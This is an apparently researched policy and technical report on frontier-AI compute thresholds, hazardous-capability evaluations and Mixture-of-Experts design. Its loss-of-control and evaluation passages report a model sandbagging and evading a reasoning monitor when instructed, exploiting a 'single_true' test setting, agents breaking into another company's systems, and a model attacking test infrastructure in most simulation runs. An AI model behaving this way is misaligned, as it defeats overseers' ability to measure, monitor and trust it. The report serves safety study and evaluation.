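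Illinois has joined them with SB 315, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Sharing a threshold across three large states makes compliance easier for companies, but it also makes it harder for any one state to change its threshold alone. If California lowered its threshold to 5 × 10^25, some developers would have to treat the same model as frontier in California but not in Illinois.

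### The federal government's two approaches

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, defines a "covered frontier model" by its cyber capabilities rather than its training compute. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA then consults other officials and decides how good a model has to be to qualify. A model trained with little compute could therefore be covered, while one trained with far more could fall outside the definition if it were excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking.

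The consequences of qualifying are formally voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Nobody outside the process can say where the threshold is. In August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The government had still not published it by mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the models it covers among the things still unclear. Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, because an attacker could learn from them and a developer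 could train for them. But a company planning a release needs to know at least roughly whether the framework will cover its model.

Critics also dispute that the arrangement is voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) points to events soon after the order. On 12 June the Department of Commerce applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, which OpenAI said was at the government's request. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, and the department imposed the export controls under powers other than those in the order. Still, a developer deciding whether to take part would have reason to consider what happened to Anthropic.

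De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a public threshold for compute or capability, from which AI developers would know whether to expect a review, while the tests that decide its outcome would stay classified. US export rules have worked similarly for decades, with published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, and classified methods of assessment.

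The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bring back a federal compute threshold. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and shows that it was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees the same day. The bill's definition of a frontier model nearly copies California's. The draft in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations, but the sponsors' summary makes clear that they mean 10^26.

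Unlike state law, the bill measures a developer's size by spending as well as revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Counting spending solves much of the problem of well-funded start-ups with little revenue. A company with $20 million in yearly sales and $1 billion in development costs would be large under the bill but not under the state laws. A laboratory with no revenue would still fall outside both higher tiers, however much it spent. Very large developers must hire a licensed independent organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

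An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The bill would require the official to consider advances in both algorithms and hardware. Cheaper hardware lets more companies reach 10^26, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to spare small firms. But companies can also use better algorithms to reach a dangerous level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Congress would have to pass a new law to do that.

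The 10^26-operation threshold would also limit the government's emergency powers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under the bill, so the Secretary could not use this power against it even if the risk were clear. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks, and the summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States therefore could not apply such rules to models below the threshold.

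### Why legislators chose compute

The most practical reason to define frontier models by training compute is that developers can estimate compute before training but can test a model's abilities only afterwards. The EU's notification rule and California's definition of a frontier developer both depend on this early estimate because they apply to models that do not yet exist.

A compute threshold also leaves less room for dispute. Engineers with the same records of a training run should arrive at similar totals, within the margins that the Commission allows, whereas experts could disagree for months about whether a model "matches" the most advanced ones. Evading the threshold also has a drawback for developers, because the obvious way to stay below it is to train with less compute, which usually produces a weaker model. With a capability test, a developer can train the model to do badly and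 then undo the change later.

Hardly any university or small company can afford to train a model that reaches a threshold of 10^26 operations. At 40% of their peak speed, H100 chips need about 69 million chip-hours to perform that many operations. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, for illustration, the computing comes to about $140 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. The threshold therefore spares smaller developers, an aim the California legislature wrote into SB 53 as "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This protection weakens every year as computing gets cheaper.

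In the same act's findings, California's legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. For now, California encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents with models below the compute threshold.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024) that compute, despite its flaws, is currently the most suitable way to identify the general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. Compute can be counted, known early and verified, and it correlates with capability and risk. Each alternative lacks at least one of these features. For example, the number of parameters ignores how long the model trained, and a company's revenue is a poor guide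 to what its model can do.

Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and conclude that it should not by itself determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. In their view, exceeding the compute threshold should lead to notification and then to closer study, such as model tests and a risk assessment, and the required safeguards should depend on the results. They also expect regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures as the technology and the market change.

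The strength of the argument depends on two kinds of mistake a compute filter can make. When a harmless model crosses the threshold, the burden is small if its developer only has to notify the regulator and run some tests, but much larger if it has to delay a release or restrict access to the weights. A low threshold is therefore easier to defend when the duties are light. When a dangerous model stays below the threshold, light duties don't help, because nobody examines the model. A compute filter therefore needs to be paired with another way to bring such models under review. Heim and Koessler advise combining compute with other measures, but this is the weaker part of current practice in the United States.

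SB 53 fits the first half of their advice well. California does not prescribe safeguards for every model above 10^26. Large developers set their own capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, test their models against them and explain what they will do if a model passes one. The EU uses compute as more than a filter, since crossing 10^25 creates a presumption of systemic risk and triggers the full set of duties. But many of those duties require evaluating the model, and the provider can contest the presumption. The EU can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which none of the compute-based American definitions allows.

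### What the tenfold gap means in practice

A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations brings its developer demanding legal duties in Europe but none under the American frontier laws. The training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, falls in this range. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with this much compute poses systemic risk, while California would not class it as a frontier model. The 30% margin of error that the Commission accepts does not change this, because the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 2.5 to put the model over the American threshold.

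The earlier example of a dense model with 100 billion parameters would cross the EU line after about 17 trillion tokens of training and the American line after about 167 trillion. To reach the American line, a developer would more likely increase both parameters and tokens, to about 316 billion and 53 trillion. At the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, a run that just reaches the EU line costs about $14 million in computing. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and because the EU has no revenue test, the start-up would face the same class of duties as a company with billions in sales.

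The gap also affects how many models a regulator must oversee. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. At the midpoints of these ranges, the European threshold would cover about twice as many models as the American one. The Commission would need more staff to examine them all with the same care, and would probably spend part of that effort on models that had fallen well behind the leaders.

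The difference between the EU and Californian thresholds matters less for a company with a model above 10^26 operations, because it must comply with both laws and can reuse much of the work. California accepts a transparency report that forms part of a larger document, such as the system card that many developers already publish with a new model. The difference matters more for the company's smaller models. If it also sells a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the EU's systemic-risk duties apply to both models, but its Californian framework has to cover only the larger one.

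Companies that sell only in the United States have the most freedom. One could train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, eight times the European threshold, and none of the three state laws would require it to publish a safety framework or report incidents. If the company later entered the European market, it would have to notify the Commission. This would give Europeans some protection, but Californians might already have been using the model for a year. American users may benefit from European rules when a developer tests a model once for all its markets, although the developer could release it in the United States first.

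Either side could narrow the gap. The Commission could raise its threshold to 10^26 by delegated act, which would free many companies that trail the leaders from the presumption and leave officials to designate the dangerous ones individually. American states could lower their thresholds, but this would cover more developers. The FRONTIER Act would rule out lowering the American threshold, because it would displace the state laws and let federal officials move the threshold only further from Europe's.

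## Which capabilities count as hazardous and how they are tested

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers, but the duties that follow concern a fairly short list of hazards. Lawmakers and companies mostly agree on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The EU's list adds harmful manipulation. Evaluators usually test for the relevant capabilities with safer substitute tasks, so the results are only as reliable as those tasks are similar to the hazardous ones.

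### The hazards on the lists

The European list is in the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to CSET, signatories must always assess CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents and harm to democratic processes as examples, and adds that signatories must write scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world.

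The table compares this list with the state laws and with the categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

| Hazard | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Expert-level help to create or release them | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Expert-level help to create or release them | Yes | No |
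| Cyberattack | Only without meaningful human supervision | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | A model evading its developer or user | Yes | AI self-improvement, a related ability |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | No |

The World Internet Conference has a broader list that includes gradual effects on employment and education. Its category of catastrophic and existential risks includes loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, its report recommends testing before deployment against thresholds set in advance.

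### Catastrophic risk in American state law

California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human supervision, commits a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had committed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes the Illinois definition as virtually identical to those of California and New York.

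If a criminal directs a model through each stage of a cyberattack on a power grid, the attack arguably falls outside the definition, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion, because a person is supervising the model. The definition does cover a model that gives a person expert-level help with CBRN weapons.

The definition also leaves out harm spread over many incidents. If fraudsters used a model to take $20,000 from each of 100,000 people, the losses would total $2 billion, but a court might treat them as 100,000 separate incidents. Manipulating an election would not count either unless it led to deaths, injuries or property loss on the required scale.

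The laws state three further exclusions. The first is information already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, as long as the source is not another foundation model. A developer is therefore not responsible under this definition if its model repeats a published article. Advice on why one person's experiment failed probably has no published equivalent, so it would not be exempt. The laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

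### How evaluators test for a hazardous capability

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the state's official policy report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, referred to a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" before California passed SB 53. Companies nevertheless follow broadly the same procedure. They describe a threat, choose a task that stands in for it, try to get the model's best performance, compare the result with what people can do, and add safeguards if the result passes a threshold. Signatories of the EU code commit to benchmarks, studies of how much a model helps people, and red-teaming, in which experts actively look for dangerous behaviour, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats such evaluations as integral to a model's whole life, so testing continues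 after release.

#### The threat model

A threat model is an account of who might cause harm, how they would do it and what stops them now. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its leading model of September 2026, has separate threat models for two kinds of attacker. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology concerns a novice who wants to make a known threat. OpenAI believes one of the novice's main obstacles is a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and seldom write down. The "Critical" threshold concerns an expert who wants to create a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that can complete the whole engineering process by itself. For the novice, OpenAI tests whether the model can correct failed experiments, and for the expert, whether it can predict how biological designs will behave.

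If developers are wrong about what stops an attacker, they test the wrong ability. Researchers from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the think tank RAND examined transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial in which novices worked with language models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A more accurate model could remove the obstacle of incorrect advice even if its users still lacked practical skill.

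The wording of a threat also affects which models count as hazardous. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons, used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the threshold now requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helped a team without replacing its best specialist might have met the earlier wording and would not meet the new one.

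#### The proxy task

Evaluators cannot build a weapon to see whether a model helps, so they use proxy tasks. For OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves and described three mistakes in each, along with the failed results. The model has to identify and correct the mistakes. The procedures are not available online, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. But passing the test does not show that a novice could understand the model's advice or carry it out.

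Cyber tests can be much more realistic, because breaking into an isolated copy of a program takes the same skill as breaking into the original. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated network, or range, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Counting completed steps gives earlier warning than counting complete attacks, because a model with a 90% chance of success at each step would complete the attack only about 3% of the time. Success on a range is still weak evidence that a model could attack a network whose defenders notice and respond.

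A model may also do well on a proxy task for the wrong reason. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known security flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore suspects that exposure to old flaws in training inflated the score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second test, which the company built from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Memory therefore probably explains part of the perfect score, but not the improvement over Sol.

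In one biology test, a model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many would bind. Early versions of Astra worked out that there was only one, because a setting in the test software had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI has retired that test.

#### Getting the model's best performance

To find out what a model could do for a determined attacker, evaluators give it tools, good instructions and plenty of computation, a process called elicitation. Elicitation can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because someone with a better method or more time could get more out of the same model. OpenAI therefore describes its results as a lower bound.

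Safety training makes capabilities harder to measure, because a model that refuses to answer looks less able than it is. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge at the stages of creating a biological threat. The threshold is 80%, the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63%, which is below the threshold. OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which adds 16 answers and raises the score to 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its own scores, and that method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, also above the threshold.

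On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released a later model, GPT-Rosalind-6, for biology work at approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as Astra, with no further training, but refuses fewer questions. On the same test it scored 78%, or 85% with its refusals counted as correct. The weights' true ability on this test is therefore probably close to the threshold, and Astra's adjusted 90% was too high. Evaluators can avoid most of the guesswork by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. OpenAI uses one in its tests for the Critical level.

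A model might also hide its ability on purpose, which is called sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitoring program that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that chose to sandbag covertly. Because Astra was following instructions, these tests don't show that it would underperform on its own.

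#### Comparison with people

A test score means little without knowing how people do on the same questions. OpenAI usually sets its thresholds for the High level at the 80th percentile of the experts tested. On TroubleshootingBench, the threshold is 36.4%, based on 12 scientists with doctorates, and Astra scored 48.4%. On an image-based virology test, where 36 experts averaged 22.1%, Astra scored 55.8% against a threshold of 31%. But on a test of errors in well-known published procedures, Astra scored 41.4% against a threshold of 54%, based on 19 scientists. Such small groups give only a rough idea of what experts can do. The tests also compare the model with experts, whereas the High level concerns how much the model would help a novice.

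An uplift trial measures that help directly by comparing people who can use the model with a control group that has only the internet. This design also suits the state laws' exclusion for publicly accessible information, since anything the control group can find is not an effect of the model. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found no comparable trial at the other six companies it examined. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that, based on this trial and other tests, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help, and released it with stricter safeguards. But a good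 written plan does not show that its author could carry it out.

The organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices to test whether language models from mid-2025 helped with practical laboratory work. It found no statistically significant effect on the main outcome. This is the best evidence that high test scores don't automatically make novices more capable, but it does not show that the effect was zero. Suppose the trial had two equal groups, and 5% of people succeed without a model and 10% with one. A trial of this size would then detect a significant difference only about one time in five. Models have also improved since, so if wrong advice held the novices back, the result may not apply to the models of late 2026.

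In contrast to the laboratory trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. These tasks leave out the physical work that the trial tested.

#### The threshold

Finally, the developer decides whether the results are high enough to require safeguards. Few of the thresholds have a firm scientific basis. For several biology tests at the Critical level, OpenAI chose the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary. At the High level, Astra passed three of four thresholds. Two of those three tests may no longer distinguish between strong models, and OpenAI is considering dropping them. OpenAI applied High safeguards as a precaution and says further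 laboratory trials could change its conclusion.

The developer that makes the decision also has a commercial interest in it. Setting a higher threshold avoids costly safeguards and limits on sales, but increases the chance of releasing a dangerous model. Outside testers can check some of the evidence, although they depend on the developer for access before release.

### Where the leading models stood in late 2026

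#### Cyberattack

Cyberattack is the hazard with the clearest evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model Astra was at the Critical level, and on 1 September the company concluded that it had reached that level. A model is at this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

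OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, along with standard tools and up to 64 subordinate AI agents. They supervised it but were not allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Astra took no more than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to take full control of the operating system. OpenAI withheld the product names and technical details because the flaws might not yet be fixed.

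The AI security company Irregular got similar results when it tested Astra for OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) that involved real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra also found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. There is strong public evidence that Astra can break into some well-protected software on its own, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, as the first condition requires.

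#### Biological and chemical weapons

Astra counts as High but not Critical in biology and chemistry, and it made little progress towards Critical. In one test, models predict how well altered versions of a virus shell will form, with 1 as a perfect score. Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529, against a threshold of 0.600. In another, on how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, the best Astra version scored 0.45 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.43, against a threshold of 0.75. The clearest gain was in predicting how mutations affect a human protein, where the score rose from 0.30 to 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60.

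SecureBio's tests of Astra gave similarly mixed results. Astra achieved the highest score SecureBio had seen on its virology test, but scored 59.2% on another test of biological knowledge, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. OpenAI published the 59.2% score as a correction on 30 October, because Astra had been able to search the web in the original test and the other models had not.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the successor that OpenAI released on 17 November. SecureBio again found mixed changes and no distinct step up in biological ability. Its most important finding was that, with the separate filtering software switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help getting past DNA order screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request.

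OpenAI has also begun to test research ability more directly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics, and another in which it carries out laboratory work in simulation. These tasks are closer to the Critical threat model than questions about failed procedures are.

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It treats Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* makes the same judgment about Mythos 5, a more restricted model, but describes it as much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, a serious finding even though the model is below the CB-2 threshold.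 MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the public evidence for the next model, Mythos 5.1. The newest automated CB-2 test that its reviewers know of dates from May 2026, so the decision depends heavily on slower evaluations by people.

#### Loss of control

No single test covers loss of control, because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. AISI measured some abilities that would help a model escape supervision. On mathematics problems solved without written reasoning, Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes at a 50% success rate, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked to keep its written reasoning within certain constraints, it did so in 93% of cases, up from 48%. Both abilities make it harder to supervise a model by reading its reasoning. AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitoring.

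Astra was better equipped than GPT-5.6 Sol to escape supervision but less likely to try, at least in OpenAI's tests. After its agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a simulation in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. A capability threshold would measure only Astra's greater ability to escape supervision, not its lower tendency to try.

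Astra remained below the High level in AI self-improvement, the ability to advance AI research. It found the cause of 78% of a set of real errors from OpenAI's research, which was below the threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research.

### Breadth and depth of hazardous capability

The claim that frontier models have a widening range of hazardous capabilities can mean that models are becoming dangerous in more domains (breadth) or more dangerous in domains where they already were (depth). Strictly, only an increase in breadth is a widening. If the threshold for a hazardous capability is 50 points in each of four domains, a model that scores 90, 20, 20 and 20 is deep but narrow, while one that scores 55, 55, 55 and 20 is broader because it passes the threshold in three domains rather than one.

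A specialised biology model may be highly capable in one hazardous field but not in others. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2, which are trained on genetic sequences, to design 16 working viruses that killed bacteria. Nobody would expect such a model to break into a computer network. A general model could help the same attacker with both biology and hacking, and its developer would then need safeguards in both fields.

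Evaluators can measure the breadth of a model's hazardous capabilities by counting the domains in which it passes a threshold. For the counts to be comparable over time, they would have to give every model the same tests with the same tools, keep the thresholds fixed, and use versions that don't refuse. They would also have to test each domain separately, because a model that is weaker overall can still be more dangerous in a particular domain. Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Claude Opus 4.8, saying that it did not advance the frontier beyond an earlier model, Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two chemical and biological tests.

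So far, developers have flagged hazardous capabilities in somewhat more domains, and then a higher level of capability within one of them. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help with CBRN weapons. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. By September, Astra had moved from High to Critical in cybersecurity and was at High or above in two of OpenAI's three domains. It had not passed the High threshold in the third, AI self-improvement. Neither OpenAI's framework nor the state laws would count a gain in harmful manipulation, so a tally based on them could miss a new area of hazard that the EU code is meant to catch.

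The record is short, and part of the change may come from the companies' caution. OpenAI classes Astra as High in biology as a precaution, so a company can add a domain to the count without proof that the model has the ability. The tests also keep changing. For Astra, OpenAI replaced two of its three biology tests for the Critical level and retired the cyber tests it had used for the High level. There is fairly good evidence that one general model can now be hazardous in both biology and cybersecurity, but there are too few comparable results to tell how fast the range of hazardous domains is growing.

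## How Mixture-of-Experts models work and what they add

Because a Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) model uses only a few of its experts for each token, a developer can make it much larger without making it much slower to train or run. Most of the largest open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 use this design. MoE models learn more from the same training compute and are especially good at storing facts, but nobody has shown that the design produces abilities a dense model could not have. Although the name suggests a team of specialists, the evidence does not show that adding experts adds fields of ability, or that this explains how one model can be hazardous in both biology and cybersecurity.

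### The path of one token

Each layer of a typical language model applies attention and then a feed-forward network, which transforms the list of numbers that represents each token. An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts, and adds a router that chooses among them.

The router stores a list of numbers for each expert. It multiplies this list by the token's list, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get the expert's score. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into weights that add up to 1. The chosen experts each process the token, and the layer adds their outputs together in proportion to the weights. If x is the token's list, s_i the score of expert i, E_i(x) that expert's output and T the set of k chosen experts, the layer's output is

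y = Σ_{i in T} g_i E_i(x), with g_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_{j in T} e^(s_j).

Suppose a layer has four experts, which score 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, and the router keeps the top two. Since e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^1.0 about 2.72, their weights are 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 = 0.27. If the first expert produces 10 at some position in its output and the second produces 20, the layer produces about 12.7 there. The layer doesn't run the other two experts for this token. Some models calculate weights for all the experts before dropping any, which would give the top two weights of 0.64 and 0.23 here. They may then rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1.

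The model makes this choice again for every token in every MoE layer. In Command A+, an open-weight model from the Canadian company Cohere, the router picks 8 of 128 experts (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026, *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*). That allows about 1.4 trillion groups of eight in a single layer. The tokens in a question about chemistry therefore take many routes through the network instead of going to a chemistry expert.

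### Load balancing and the size of the experts

The experts start with random parameters and learn together with the router during training, without anyone assigning them subjects. If an expert happens to receive more tokens early on, it gets more training, so its outputs improve and the router learns to give it higher scores. The neglected experts can end up learning hardly anything, leaving the developer with parameters that contribute little.

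Developers usually prevent this with a load-balancing loss, a penalty added to the prediction error. For each expert, a common version multiplies the share of tokens it received by the average probability the router gave it. It then adds up these products and multiplies the sum by the number of experts. If a router sends each token to one of four experts and uses all four equally, the result is 4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If it sends every token to the same expert with complete confidence, the result is 4. Training lowers the penalty along with the error, which pushes the router towards even use. If the penalty is too strong, the router sends some tokens to experts that handle them less well, so developers accept some imbalance. In Command A+, half of the experts account for about 62% of the routing.

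Because tokens are spread over many experts, each expert also learns from only a fraction of them. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group, gives this as the reason MoE models train best with larger batches. A batch is the group of examples that a model processes between adjustments.

Many recent models also have one or more shared experts, which process every token. These experts can learn what all text has in common, so the others do not each have to learn it. Tian and colleagues got the best results with a small proportion of shared experts and recommend using just one in large models.

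Another common change is to use more, smaller experts. If a layer has 8 experts and uses 2, there are 28 possible pairs. Cutting each expert into four and using 8 of the resulting 32 takes about the same computation but gives about 10.5 million possible combinations. Tian and colleagues found that making experts smaller improved the model up to a point and then made it worse, and that this point came sooner when load balancing was poor. An earlier study by Ludziejewski and colleagues had found that smaller experts were always better. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference partly to having tested smaller experts and partly to having tuned the training settings for each compute budget.

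### Total and active parameters

An MoE model has two parameter counts. Its total parameters include every expert, while its active parameters include only the experts that process a given token and the parts that process all tokens, such as attention. The table gives both counts for some open-weight models.

| Model | Developer | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
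| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alibaba | 2025 | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4% |
| Command A+ | Cohere | 2026 | 218 billion | 25 billion | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 6% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | about 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 5% |

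Neither the total nor the active parameter count alone shows how capable a model is. Tian and colleagues cite DeepSeekMoE, an earlier model with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters, which performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. Since only active parameters count towards training compute, a developer can add experts without coming closer to a compute threshold.

The active parameters determine most of the arithmetic. Mistral Large 4 needs about 98 billion operations to process a token, while a dense model with 1.05 trillion parameters would need about 2.1 trillion. But all the experts have to be in memory, because the model may use any of them for the next token. At two bytes per parameter, Mistral Large 4 takes up 2.1 terabytes, which fills 15 of Nvidia's 141-gigabyte H200 chips. A dense model with 49 billion parameters would fit on one. Developers can save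 memory by storing parameters less precisely. Salomone and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Command A+ on a single Nvidia B200 chip but used eight A100 chips for the 16-bit version.

When the experts are on different chips, the model has to send tokens between them. Suppose a model represents each token by 4,096 two-byte numbers, and in each of 32 layers it sends the token to eight experts on other chips and collects their outputs. It moves about 4 megabytes of data per token. Chips with the most heavily used experts also delay the others, so load balancing affects speed as well as learning. Some training systems limit how many tokens an expert can process. Tokens over the limit skip that expert, which saves time but means they miss its computation.

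Much less is known about closed models. Google has confirmed that Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 use MoE but has not published their parameter counts. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4 as an MoE model and cites OpenAI's technical report on it, but OpenAI declined in that report to give the model's size or details of its architecture. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) describes a trend towards MoE among multimodal models and notes that companies keep most details of how they train frontier models secret. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much of a closed model's ability comes from MoE and how much from its data, post-training or training compute.

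### What the experts specialise in

Some systems do consist of specialists in the ordinary sense. *MoDEM* (Simonds, Kurniawan and Lau, 2024) combined separate language models for health, mathematics, science, coding and everything else. A small classifier read each request and sent the whole request to one model. It chose the right field 97% of the time on questions like those it was trained on, and 81% of the time on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The combined system did better than a general model of similar size, especially in mathematics. Developers had trained the specialist models on material from their own fields before they were combined.

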